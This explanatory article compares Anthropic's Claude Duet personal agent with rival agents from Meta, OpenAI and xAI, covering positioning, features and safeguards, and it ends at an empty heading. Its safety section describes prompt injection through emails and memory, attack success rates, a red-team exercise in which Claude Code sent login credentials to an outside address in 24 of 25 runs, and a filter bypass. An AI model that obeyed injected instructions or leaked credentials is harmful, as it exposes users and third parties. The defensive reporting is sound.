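# How Anthropic positioned Claude Duet against Meta Muse, OpenAI Dots and xAI Grok Bot

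## Proactive personal agents and the four launches of 2026

Claude Duet is a personal AI agent from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the app monitors a user's connected accounts, flags what needs attention and asks before acting on the user's behalf. Anthropic opened it on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, its term for an early product released to a limited group to learn how people use it and how it fails. Three rivals were already on the market: xAI's Grok Bot, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

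All four products work in much the same way, so Duet differs from the others largely in its positioning. Positioning is a company's choice of whom a product is for, what it is for and how to set it apart from rivals.

### From chatbot to proactive agent

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. The Associated Press used email as an example in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026). A chatbot helps a person word a reply, while an agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the person might want to say and send the answer by itself. A personal agent does this kind of work for one person, across that person's email, calendar and other accounts.

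Most AI products revolve around a chat session that the user starts and watches, and that ends when the conversation stops. In *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), SpaceXAI says it wants an agent that outlasts any one session and can carry responsibility on its own.

Companies tend to call such products "always-on", but an always-on agent isn't necessarily proactive. It may spend the night on a job that its user handed over at six o'clock. A proactive agent looks for work itself and contacts the user first. When SpaceXSI released Grok Bot in August, for example, it mostly described people handing work to bots. Then in November, its *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) listed, as one of the main improvements since the beta, the bots' ability to recognise work that needed doing and offer to take it on.

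### One cycle of work, from inbox to reminder

Shao's Fortune article *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (2026) illustrates the idea behind Duet with unpaid invoices. Suppose the owner of a small design studio emailed a client an invoice in September, due in thirty days, and then forgot about it. A chatbot would be little help, because the owner would have to remember the invoice to ask about it.

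The agent starts by reading through the inbox and accounting program its owner has given it access to, which it does at intervals. It finds the invoice among the sent mail, notes that the due date has passed and finds no matching payment. How often it checks depends partly on usage limits, which cap how much work a subscriber's plan allows in a given period. Shao reports that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours because continual checking would reach those limits much faster. A delay of a few hours doesn't matter for an overdue invoice, but it might for a client's request to move a meeting forward to noon.

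OpenAI limits this stage differently. In what it calls proactive research, a dot searches the connected apps with read-only tools while its user is busy elsewhere (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). These tools let the dot read a message but not alter or send one.

Reading carries its own risk because anyone can email the studio. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to try to make an agent act against its user's wishes. For example, an email that looks like a payment query might contain an instruction to forward the studio's client list. Anthropic names defences against such attacks among Duet's safeguards.

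Next the agent has to judge whether the invoice is worth the owner's time. Anthropic makes this judgment its main selling point. It says it built Duet to decide what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first. Duet puts the most important items in a short brief each morning, and for the rest of the day it messages the user only when something needs attention. An agent that reports every bill the day after it falls due soon gives the owner too many messages to check, while one that waits too long leaves the debt unpaid for longer. The agent also has access only to what is in the connected apps. If the client paid by cheque and nobody entered the payment in the accounting program, the agent will treat the bill as unpaid.

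If the bill is unpaid, the agent opens the original invoice, checks earlier correspondence for the right tone and drafts a reminder with the invoice attached. Muse, Dots and Grok Bot do this sort of work on a cloud computer, a virtual machine in a data centre where the agent keeps working while the user's devices are off. The studio owner can close the laptop and find the reminder ready in the morning. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Muse's version as a computer on Meta's servers that connects to a person's email or calendar and can control it. *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (SpaceXAI, 2026) says that Grok Bot's machine has a browser and a terminal, a window for typed commands. Anthropic likewise promises that Duet continues working after the user steps away.

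The agent then reaches the approval step, where it pauses to ask the user before an action such as sending, paying, signing or deleting. The owner reads the draft and can send it, change it or drop it. The pause comes at this point because a poor draft takes only a few seconds to discard, but nobody can take back a curt demand once it has reached a client who paid last week.

The companies describe the approval step in similar terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. OpenAI lets users define what a dot may do alone, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). In a demonstration on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, the agent fills in a county health permit form for a new café and pays the $640 fee once the owner approves. A proactive agent may therefore start work without permission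 and still need permission to finish it, and how much a user has to trust it depends heavily on when its maker has it stop for approval.

Once the owner agrees, the agent sends the reminder from the owner's account. Reynar relays a similar case from OpenAI, in which an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. This is the company's own anecdote, and it doesn't show how often a dot wrongly flags an invoice as missing.

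The last stage is memory. The agent can note that this client pays late and that the owner softened the second sentence of the draft. Meta says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and SpaceXAI says in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) that bots learn how their users like things done. Duet starts with the memory a subscriber has already built up in the ordinary Claude app. A week later, the agent checks whether the client has paid. If not, it drafts a firmer reminder and asks the owner for approval again.

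### Connectors and the browser

To read the inbox and send the reminder, the agent needs access to other companies' software. One way to get it is through a connector, a link that lets an agent read or act in an outside app such as Gmail or Slack. OpenAI calls its equivalents plugins. A connector typically uses the app's API, the interface its maker provides for other programs. The agent can use the API to request all unpaid invoices and get back a list of names, amounts and dates, without having to find them on a screen.

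However, somebody has to build each connector first, and the companies compete on how many they have. Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for Duet, while *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) gives more than 4,000 apps for Dots. These totals are little help in judging whether an agent suits a particular user. The studio owner needs two or three connectors, and the agent is of limited use if it has none for the accounting program.

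An agent can also reach a service through a web browser, which it operates much as a person would, by loading a page, reading it, typing into the boxes and clicking. This suits shops and booking sites. A small hotel has little reason to build an interface for other people's software, but it already has a booking form for its guests, and an agent that can fill in the form can book a room without any extra work by the hotel. SpaceXAI promotes Grok Bot for "platforms with no clean API or MCP" (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools), and Meta says that Muse can open a browser and fill out forms. The studio's agent would also need a browser if the client accepted invoices only through its supplier website.

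Browsing is more fragile than using a connector. A redesigned page can confuse the agent, and many sites require a login. On 2 December, Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). SpaceXSI listed faster and more reliable browser use among its chief improvements in November, which suggests that browsing in the beta had needed work. Before Duet appeared, Anthropic let subscribers direct Claude from a phone to do tasks on their own computers. CIO Dive reported that Claude looked for a connector first when doing these tasks.

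### Four launches in ten weeks

The idea of a proactive personal agent predated August. CIO Dive reported that a string of agent pilots by AI companies followed the release of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Later products were compared with OpenClaw. *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), a round-up of reactions, quotes the technology commentator Dare Obasanjo, who writes that Grok Bot seems to have brought OpenClaw to "the masses", though he was relying on what others said and declined to use Grok Bot on principle. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news item drawn from the newsletter Platformer, mentions two early agents from smaller companies: Town, which takes work tasks by message through an AI avatar, and Instinct, a messaging agent for personal use.

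The larger companies then followed one another within ten weeks:

- **11 August:** xAI and the coding-tool company Cursor released Grok Bot in beta, as Hall (2026), in *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app*, reported.
- **8 September:** Meta launched Muse in the United States, for adults who want help with everyday tasks and long-term goals.
- **29 September:** OpenAI presented Dots at its DevDay conference and published OpenAI's *Introducing dots* the same day.
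- **21 October:** Anthropic opened the waitlist for Duet to American subscribers on its Pro and Max plans.

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and now trades under a SpaceX name, which was SpaceXAI when Grok Bot came out and SpaceXSI by November.

The launches came three or four weeks apart, and competition may well have influenced their dates. Keverenge presents Dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse, and Shao suggests that Duet may be partly defensive, a way to stop Claude's subscribers from handing their daily tasks to a rival's assistant. Competition explains the products less well, since three weeks is very little time to build an agent that handles people's email and money. SpaceXAI says Grok Bot began as an internal prototype. In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Tag, which follows discussions in Slack and returns to unresolved tasks, and in September it updated Claude to keep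 working on assignments after users closed their laptops. Duet put similar abilities into an app for individuals.

### The first place a user turns

Four companies wanted such a product at once because of people's habits as much as technology. Shao argues that a personal assistant could become the first place people turn when they need something done, because it gathers information from their email, calendar and other apps, remembers their preferences and acts across all those services. A company without its own assistant might then lose those daily interactions. Anthropic could lose them even among people who prefer Claude. The studio owner, for example, might think Claude writes better but still let another company's agent write the reminder because that agent found the invoice.

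Memory makes switching agents even harder. After half a year, the agent has a record of which clients pay late and how the owner likes to address them, and a rival's agent would have to learn it all again. Connectors make switching easier, since the owner can link the same inbox to a second agent in a few minutes. What the agent has learned from working with a user is therefore a bigger obstacle to switching than the data in the user's accounts.

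Companies also have a financial reason to be first. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which it can do only for purchases that pass through Muse. Anthropic and OpenAI launched their agents inside paid subscriptions, so customers who use them daily have a reason to keep paying.

So far there is little evidence of the habit. Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks. That is quick adoption, but he also said that about a quarter of them used the service on any given day. Distrust may hold others back, because an agent is of little use until its owner gives it access to the accounts where a mistake would do the most harm. Tsai, a software developer who does not trust xAI or Meta with personal data, nevertheless guesses that most people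 will "throw caution to the wind" to get results.

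## Claude Duet: an agent for professionals and small businesses

Anthropic says it built Duet for professionals and small business owners "with more on their plates than they can ...", and expects it to be most useful to those who juggle many decisions a day. Two rivals, Muse and Dots, were already popular with consumers when Duet appeared, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026).

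On its product page, Anthropic also calls Duet a personal AI assistant, but most of what it does for its user is office work.

The term "small business" covers a wide range of businesses. The product page's demonstration follows the owner of a café chain with a $410,000 contract up for renewal, a Chicago branch about to open and a venture capital round under way. DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*, a Chinese article whose title jokes that Duet still thinks only of work, describes the intended users as employees and company managers. A freelance designer and the café owner run very different businesses, but both have clients, invoices and a crowded calendar to manage, and this shared work defines Duet's audience better than company size does.

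### From the morning brief to the finished document

Duet is a separate app for iOS and Android, and it also runs in a browser on claude.ai. The day starts with the morning brief. In the café demonstration it has five items:

- A job candidate's other offer expires at six that evening, and interview invitations for all three finalists are ready.
- A customer has marked up the $410,000 renewal and wants 60 days to pay. Duet has summarised the changes.
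- The Chicago branch needs a health permit.
- An investor meets on Thursday at ten. Duet has rebuilt the slides with third-quarter figures, and two of them need the owner's eye.
- Customers received 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, 19 of them from one location, and the refunds are drafted.

Each item includes a deadline, a sum of money or a decision for the owner to make. Duet has already done some of the work on each one, whereas an ordinary to-do list would only have shown that the refunds were due.

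For the rest of the day, Duet is supposed to stay quiet unless something needs the user. In the demonstration, it has built a 41-item checklist for the Chicago opening from the chain's last two openings. It reports that 33 items are done or on track, that it is watching seven, and that one needs the owner today. It also mentions that the espresso machine installation has slipped to 10 November, four days before the opening. Most owners would probably want to know about the delay even though they don't have to do anything about it, so even in Anthropic's own script, "needs your attention" includes some updates that are only for information.

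Fixed rules could handle part of this sorting, such as flagging every invoice more than thirty days old. It would be hard to write rules that recognize that a candidate's rival offer makes today's interviews urgent, so Duet relies on a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for that. Anthropic released the model on 22 September, a month before Duet. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that it matches the company's Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. Running costs matter more for a proactive agent than for a chatbot, because the agent uses the model every time it checks the accounts, even if it finds nothing. DoNews reports that Muse checks about every 30 minutes and Duet every few hours.

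All messages between the user and Duet stay in one running thread. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) compares this to messaging a teammate, by text or by voice. A greeting and a week-long project both start there, so the user never has to find the right conversation or choose a mode. The drawback is that a busy thread mixes subjects. If three drafts are waiting and the user types "send it", Duet has to work out which one the user means.

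Voice suits people who are away from their desks. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, talks through his to-dos with Duet on walks. Chelsea Larsson, who leads a design team at the company, hands Duet her list before she goes out with her children and reads the results in the evening. Karan Ahuja, the head of the Duet team, uses it to schedule interviews with users and ship code.

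Duet returns finished work, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. When the café owner complains that slide six is too busy, Duet splits it in two, with revenue per café on one slide and margin per café on the other. It also manages the data room, the folder of company papers that investors inspect before investing. The folder has 23 of the 26 documents it needs. Duet offers to fetch two of the missing ones and explains that the third, the minutes of a board meeting, needs the owner's sign-off.

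Anthropic also lists much bigger jobs, including sales forecasts, dashboards and web apps. Subscribers could already give Claude tasks like these in the ordinary app. The morning brief and the unprompted messages are the newer part of Duet.

The connectors Anthropic chose to feature also suggest that Duet is aimed at office work. The product page shows the logos of 15 services, out of the more than 6,000 connectors and plugins that Anthropic advertises. They include QuickBooks for accounts, Gusto for payroll, Ramp for company spending, HubSpot for customer records, Docusign for contracts and Shopify for online shops. None of the 15 is an airline, a hotel site or a restaurant booking service, though some of the others may well be.

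### A client call before a flight

Anthropic's announcement describes a brand strategist with an upcoming client call. Duet prepared a briefing, noticed that the call fell just before her flight and offered to reschedule the call. Januschewsky (2026), who advises small firms in the German-speaking countries, retells the case in *Claude Duet: Neuer proaktiver Agent, nur für die USA* and writes that this is exactly the kind of attention he expects from an assistant.

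An ordinary calendar could easily miss the problem. Suppose the call runs from 2:00 to 2:30 and the plane leaves at 4:00. The calendar shows no conflict because the two entries don't overlap, but the strategist has to reach the airport well before 4:00 and could be in the security queue during the call. To spot the clash, an agent has to know about the flight, perhaps from the calendar or the airline's confirmation email, and allow for a taxi ride that may not appear in either. It also has to do this while preparing a client briefing, which has nothing to do with travel.

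Duet offered to move the call and left the decision to her. That was sensible, because an agent can't have all the information relevant to the choice. She might have planned to take the call in the departure lounge, or the client might have had no other free hour that week.

The case is weak evidence. Anthropic chose it, and one success doesn't show how often Duet misses a clash like this or proposes moving a call unnecessarily.

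### Errands Duet does badly and actions it can't take

Published accounts differ on how Duet is limited in handling personal errands. According to Dotson, Anthropic designed the agent around work, so it won't treat personal errands such as booking tickets "as urgently". Januschewsky writes that Duet handles private errands such as ticket bookings less well than work tasks, and DoNews also describes it as weaker at personal chores.

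The difference matters to anyone thinking of using Duet outside work. If Duet only gave errands a lower priority, a user could overcome that by asking directly, for example by typing "book two seats for Saturday". But asking directly doesn't help much if Duet is worse at the booking itself.

All three writers are paraphrasing Anthropic, but the second reading looks more likely because two accounts, written in different languages, agree on it. Dotson may also have combined two separate points, since the remark comes right after a warning that Duet may misjudge what is urgent.

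Duet can still do errands such as buying concert tickets, although it does them less well and Anthropic built it with other tasks in mind. It has a cloud computer with its own browser, and it can pay for things through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Duet first confirms the item with the user. Link then asks the user to approve the spending and pays with a virtual card, so the shop never receives the real card number.

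At launch, Duet couldn't show users its browser, which made some errands awkward. Most people like to see the seating plan before they pay for a seat, for example, but with Duet they had to rely on a description. It also couldn't log in to websites with passwords saved in 1Password, a password manager, though Anthropic said this would follow. Many ticket sites require an account, so the missing logins may partly explain Duet's weakness with errands. Anthropic could finish both features without changing whom Duet is for.

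Anthropic has also barred Duet from trading securities or transferring money between accounts, even if the user agrees. These limits are unrelated to Duet's focus on work over private life, since a business owner might want a transfer between company accounts as much as a private customer would.

Duet can also fail at office work. Anthropic warns that it may misread an email thread. A client who ends a discussion about price with "let's leave it there for now" might be accepting the price or putting off the whole project. If Duet guessed wrong, it would base its next draft on a decision the client hadn't made.

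Duet focuses on work, but it also affects private life. Larsson, for example, hands over her list before she goes out with her children. Duet gives her time for her family by taking over work, whereas an agent such as Muse, which DoNews compares to a household manager, takes over personal tasks such as shopping and booking tickets.

### Cowork, Claude Tag and the path to Duet

Anthropic had been building agents for office work since January, and the first grew out of Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Claude Code can write and run programs, and the software developer Simon Willison had argued for some time that this made it a general agent disguised as a developer tool. It could help with almost any task on a computer, but most office workers didn't know how to work with it.

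On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which put the same abilities into the Claude desktop app. Anthropic described it as "Claude Code for the rest of your work" (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*). Cowork ran on the user's computer and could open files there. At first only Mac users on the Max plan had access, and Pro subscribers got it four days later.

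Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic presented Cowork as a move from conversation to delegation. The user sets a task, and Cowork plans it and carries it out. Axios also raised the common complaint that many AI tools produce "workslop", work so full of mistakes that people lose time correcting it. Anthropic replied that it had built Cowork on the same architecture as Claude Code because software engineers wouldn't trust a tool whose output needed constant correction.

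The complaint applies more strongly to Duet. A Cowork user at least asked for the report that turned out badly, but Duet also prepares drafts that nobody requested, and each one takes time to read even if the user throws it away.

Over the next six months Anthropic added most of the parts that Duet would later need. Anthropic dates them as follows:

- **25 February:** Cowork users could schedule tasks to repeat, such as a report every Monday.
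- **17 March:** Pro and Max subscribers began to get a single lasting thread through which they could direct Cowork from a phone.
- **7 July:** Cowork began to run in the cloud, starting with the Max plan. It kept working with the laptop closed, and scheduled tasks no longer needed any device to be online.

Before July, Januschewsky directed Claude from his phone with a feature called Dispatch, which sent each task to a computer that had to stay switched on. During his holiday, that computer was a Mac mini in his office. Duet has its own cloud computer, so he no longer needed the Mac mini.

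Claude for Small Business came out on 13 May with 15 workflows. Anthropic later aimed Duet at both professionals and small businesses.

By July a subscriber could schedule Claude to look through an inbox every morning, even with every device switched off, but still had to think of the task and set it up. Claude Tag, which Anthropic introduced on 23 June for companies that use Slack, came closer to a proactive agent. Employees can tag Claude in a conversation to give it a job. In its ambient mode, Quartz (2026) reported, Claude also acts on its own initiative, for example by bringing up relevant news from elsewhere in the organisation.

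Claude Tag is for teams, though. Everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude, can see what it is doing and can take over a task from a colleague. An administrator decides which tools and data it may use, so that what it learns in the legal department doesn't reach the engineers. Duet takes similar initiative for one person, who connects the accounts and makes the decisions alone. A freelancer has no administrator, and Claude Tag isn't available on individual plans.

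On 16 September Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat, so that users could ask a quick question or hand over a whole presentation in the same conversation without choosing a mode. Five weeks later it opened Duet as a separate app, which is a little odd given that merger. Januschewsky doubts that the two apps will stay separate for long. Anthropic says it will decide how they work together based on early users' experience. A separate app may be the easier way to experiment, because it keeps unprompted messages away from millions of people who only want to ask Claude a question.

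Anthropic released more products for work after Duet. On 12 November it launched Claude Meetings, which joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant and takes notes. Anthropic's *Articles* list another launch from the same day, Claude for Manufacturing, which helps manufacturers draft quotes, quality reports and requests to suppliers.

### Why Anthropic chose work

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep focusing on office work. In April it said that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year. Shao notes that this number had doubled in two months and sees Duet's audience as an extension of the company's focus on work.

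Those customers together were worth at least $1 billion a year. A Pro subscription cost $20 a month in January, or $240 a year, so it takes more than 4,000 Pro subscribers to match one of those customers. At the top Max price of $200 a month, it takes more than 400 subscribers.

The same figures make it unlikely that Anthropic built Duet mainly for the subscription money. The preview excluded its large customers, since Team and Enterprise plans have to wait for access. Duet could still help Anthropic's enterprise business indirectly. An accountant who gets used to the morning brief might ask for Claude at the office. Anthropic also learns how an agent behaves with access to real inboxes and invoices before it offers the product to companies that spend a million dollars a year. Anthropic hasn't given these as its reasons, but they fit the order in which it is opening access.

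Designing the agent for work also saved Anthropic some effort, because it had much more to build on than it would have had for a shopping agent. It already had connectors for accounting and customer records, and it had spent most of the year teaching Claude to produce spreadsheets and slides. In September it had released a plugin for Salesforce, a program that sales teams use to track their customers. The plugin included 37 ready-made sales skills, which are sets of instructions Claude follows to do repeatable tasks.

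### Personal Finance in Claude

On 5 November, two weeks after Duet, Anthropic released a beta of Personal Finance in Claude, which lets subscribers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. They can see their balances and spending on one page and ask Claude questions about them, such as how much they spent on restaurants in October or which loan costs the most in interest.

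Anthropic's emphasis on work has never covered everything Claude does. The product that asks for access to people's mortgages was not Anthropic's first for private life. On 12 January, the day Cowork came out, Anthropic also let Claude read subscribers' health and fitness data on their phones, so that they could ask about their sleep or workouts.

In the personal products, Claude reads a person's private data and answers questions about it. Anthropic describes Personal Finance as a way to see and ask, and its launch note mentions no payments or transfers. Cowork, Claude Tag and Duet, by contrast, carry out tasks. In 2026 Anthropic let Claude discuss almost any part of a subscriber's life, but it built agents that carry out tasks mostly for work.

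Duet's purchases through Link blur this division, because a subscriber can have Duet buy a birthday present as easily as printer paper. Small business owners blur it further. The owner of a design studio may pay the rent on the studio and the rent at home from the same account, so a question about business finances is often about household finances too. The launch note for Personal Finance doesn't mention Duet, but if Anthropic ever let Duet watch the accounts linked there, Duet could warn the owner that a late client payment would leave too little for the rent at home. Duet would then be a household agent as well as an office one.

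So the focus on work is much more true of Duet than of Anthropic, and it looks more like a starting point than a fixed boundary. Duet isn't good at running errands mostly because it lacks certain features, and Anthropic has already promised one of them.

### Few outside tests

There is little independent evidence of how well Duet works. Januschewsky couldn't try it because the preview was open only to US subscribers, and he wrote on 22 October that no independent check existed yet. Ten days after the launch, Bonifacic (2026) still told readers in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* that they would first need to join a waitlist. The accounts of regular use come from Cherny, Larsson and Ahuja, who all work for Anthropic, and none of the three gives a figure for how often Duet got something wrong.

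A tester can see within a morning whether Duet writes a decent email. Its main selling point is deciding what to leave out of the brief, and that takes weeks to judge, because the tester has to do the work Duet is supposed to save by reading the whole inbox and looking for what the brief missed.

The closest thing to such a test involves Cowork, an older product that waits for instructions. Januschewsky left it running alone in his office for two weeks while he was on holiday and estimates that 99% of its work went smoothly. One man's estimate for Cowork is weak evidence of how well Duet judges what is urgent. The remaining 1% was a well-made phishing message, a fraudulent email designed to trick its reader, which Cowork didn't recognise. This failure is more relevant to Duet, which reads the same kind of email. No harm came of it, because Januschewsky had set Cowork to leave everything in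 the mailbox as a draft.

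## Duet's promises about permission and private data

Anthropic wants people to see Duet as "a partner you can trust". Trust matters more for Duet than for a chatbot because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that reads email and sends messages constantly decides where information should go. The studio owner's inbox holds contracts, bank details and perhaps a letter from a doctor. To write even a short payment reminder, Duet reads some of these, picks what belongs in the message and chooses who receives it. A mistake can also hurt people who never signed up for Duet, such as a client whose contract goes to the wrong address.

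Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes two ways to limit the harm an agent can do, and Duet uses both. A company can supervise the agent by having a person or a program check its actions, or contain it by keeping some things entirely out of its reach.

### An email from a stranger

Suppose a stranger emails the design studio, claims to be a client's new bookkeeper and asks for the client's bank details. Duet finds the email on one of its regular checks.

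The email might contain a prompt injection, which is a set of hidden instructions meant for the model. Duet's defences against this come from Anthropic's research on agents that use web browsers. Ideally, the model treats the hidden instructions as text it has read and follows instructions only from its user.

That doesn't always work. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's behaviour. The risk from any one email is therefore small, but a studio's address is usually public and an attacker can write to it as often as they like.

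The stranger may not need hidden text, because Duet might mistake the request for a routine enquiry and draft a reply with the account number in it. To prevent this kind of leak, Anthropic gave Duet a new classifier, a program that sorts messages into those that are safe to send and those that aren't. It works separately from the model that wrote the draft, and it also checks what Duet uploads through its browser. Anthropic also added a safety system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model.

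Duet's rules are stricter for some kinds of private information than for others. According to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026), Duet must not send login credentials, government ID numbers, or complete bank account and payment card numbers, even when the user tells it to. It may share other private information, including health and financial details, only with the user's explicit consent. Telling Duet to send the information can count as consent.

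The client's full account number falls under the strictest rule, so the classifier should block the draft. Duet can then remove the number and submit a new version for approval. If the stranger asks only how much the client still owes the studio, that is probably a financial detail Duet may share with consent, and a distracted "yes, answer her" from the owner could be enough. The rules protect a short list of numbers even when the owner makes a mistake, but much of the other private information in the inbox is protected only if the owner is paying attention.

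The strict rule could also interfere with ordinary work. Many small businesses print their bank account number on invoices so that clients can pay them. Applied literally, the rule would stop Duet from attaching such an invoice to a payment reminder. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks may flag harmless messages and miss sensitive ones during the preview.

Another program, the auto mode classifier, checks whether the action itself matches what the user wanted. The owner never asked Duet to send client records to an unknown address, so this check might stop the email even if the leak classifier missed the account number. The auto mode classifier runs outside the model doing the task, which protects it from instructions hidden in web pages.

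The auto mode classifier comes from Claude Code, where it misses about 17% of overeager actions, meaning steps that go beyond what the user asked for. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (2026), a critique written by an AI model, notes that Anthropic warns programmers not to let auto mode replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. In Duet, the approval step is the human review.

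### What the owner approves

If Duet still tries to reply to the stranger, it shows the owner the proposed message and everyone who would receive it, so the owner can notice the unfamiliar address. The approval request is handled outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can trigger approval for the owner. Background routines follow the same rules.

Accounts differ on which messages need approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) lists sending a message, making a payment, signing a document and deleting content among the actions that Duet must show the user first. Pogorelec writes that Duet asks before sending "potentially sensitive messages", and a Chinese-language summary of Anthropic's safety page also includes this qualification. The narrower version is probably right, since both writers worked from the more detailed document. If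 so, Duet may confirm a meeting time without asking, and the owner relies on software to recognise which messages are sensitive.

Duet needs approval every time it makes a payment or opens a new account. According to the Chinese summary, it has no "don't ask again" setting for these actions, whereas OpenAI lets users define what a dot may do alone. Anthropic also bars Duet from accessing someone else's account, even if the owner approves. This protects, for example, a business partner whose password the owner knows.

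Asking more often doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but an owner who has approved forty harmless replies may well approve the next one without checking the recipient's address. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

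Approval may work better in Duet than it did in Claude Code, where a programmer has to judge technical commands, some of them long and obscure. The studio owner has to judge an email to a client, and few people are better able to decide whether to send it.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong. Duet's users can see less of the work in progress. They can follow a task list and give new instructions while Duet works, but at launch they couldn't watch its browser or take control of it, so they had less chance to notice a mistake before the next approval request.

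### Passwords outside the model

The safeguards above depend on a model or a person making the right judgment. For passwords, Anthropic relies mainly on containment.

In an internal exercise in February, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could access would have prevented the theft.

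Anthropic says Duet can't see the user's passwords, browser cookies (the small files that keep someone logged in to a website) or the sign-in tokens that give connectors access to an account. When a website asks for a password, the user types it into a form in the Claude app. The password is encrypted and goes straight to the cloud browser, which fills in the site's login page. For connected apps, the model works with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real token when the request goes out.

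The browser runs on its own virtual machine. The model can use only a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, and it gets back only the page's text and any downloaded files. The browser identifies itself to websites as an agent. Before the launch, Anthropic contacted some large sites so they could choose whether to refuse the browser's requests.

If the stranger had asked for the studio's email password, Duet couldn't have sent it, because the password is hidden from Duet. But hiding a password doesn't limit what an agent can do after it has signed in. An agent with access to the account can forward every message in the inbox without knowing the password, just as a person at an unlocked computer can, so Duet still needs the classifiers and the approval step.

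The password form creates its own risk, because an attacker could build a convincing copy. Anthropic warns users that a genuine request appears only during a sign-in they started.

### Old connections and lasting memory

Apps that a subscriber has already connected to Claude carry over to Duet. This saves some setup but changes what the earlier permission covers. Someone who connected Gmail to search for old receipts might find that an agent now reads the inbox every few hours.

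Disconnecting an app stops new access in both Claude and Duet, but anything Duet has already saved to its memory stays there until the user resets that memory. If the studio owner disconnects a folder shared with a client, the client's budget may still be in Duet's memory. Deleting the account removes all stored information.

Memory can also prolong an attack. In May, Anthropic warned that if a malicious instruction gets into an agent's stored memory, the agent loads it again every time it starts. Duet uses memory to remember how its owner writes to clients. If it also saved an instruction from a malicious email there, it could keep following that instruction for weeks.

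### The plan for 1Password

Claude could use logins saved in 1Password before Duet existed, and Anthropic has promised the same for Duet. In *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials*, Dent (2026) reported in July that people could use Claude agents for personal chores this way without exposing their credentials. In the version planned for Duet, the user would approve each request for a login, and the model still wouldn't see the password.

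Even so, the plan would greatly widen what Duet can reach. A connector covers one app, and its maker can limit what other programs may do there. A saved login would usually let Duet do everything its owner can do on a website. A password manager may hold logins for a bank, a health insurer and the tax office, which the studio owner might not have thought to connect.

Duet's ban on transfers would still apply at the bank, but the agent could read the statements. It would also see more pages that might contain hidden instructions.

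In *Anthropic's New Agent Has No Cute Mascot*, Pearl (2026) responds to the plan in Gizmodo with "Hey, no rush, Anthropic. Take your time with that one." This caution is reasonable even if the password handling works exactly as Anthropic describes. Keeping the password secret protects the user against login theft, but the greater danger may be a mistake by an agent that is already signed in.

### Inherited and new safeguards

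Pearl also complains that Anthropic's long section on safety mostly repeats that Duet has the same measures as Claude and Claude Code. That's largely true. The framework for trustworthy agents also guides Claude Code and Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's own browser. The auto mode classifier also protects Claude and Claude Code. Duet handles credentials as Claude Managed Agents, a service for businesses, does, and its prompt injection defences come from earlier browser research. The main additions for Duet are the leak classifier and its system prompt.

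Anthropic openly presents the safeguards as the product of years of work on agents. The additions for Duet cover writing to clients, suppliers and strangers, which Duet does far more than Claude Code, because a coding agent mostly changes files and runs programs.

Reuse can also make a product more secure, because a safeguard that has been in use for a year has had more time to fail and get fixed than one written for a launch. Anthropic's review of its earlier products found that standard isolation tools had held up, while software Anthropic had written itself was often the weakest part. In one case, a filter built for Claude Cowork let an attacker's file upload through because the destination was Anthropic's own service.

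But a safeguard that works for programmers may not work as well for a design studio. The Stochastic Parrot searched the documents linked in Anthropic's safety section and found no mention of Duet. Anthropic had promised more detail within days, and by 26 October it had published a safety page about Duet. That page answers much of the complaint about missing explanations, but only testing can show how well the borrowed safeguards work in the new product.

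### Tests without published error rates

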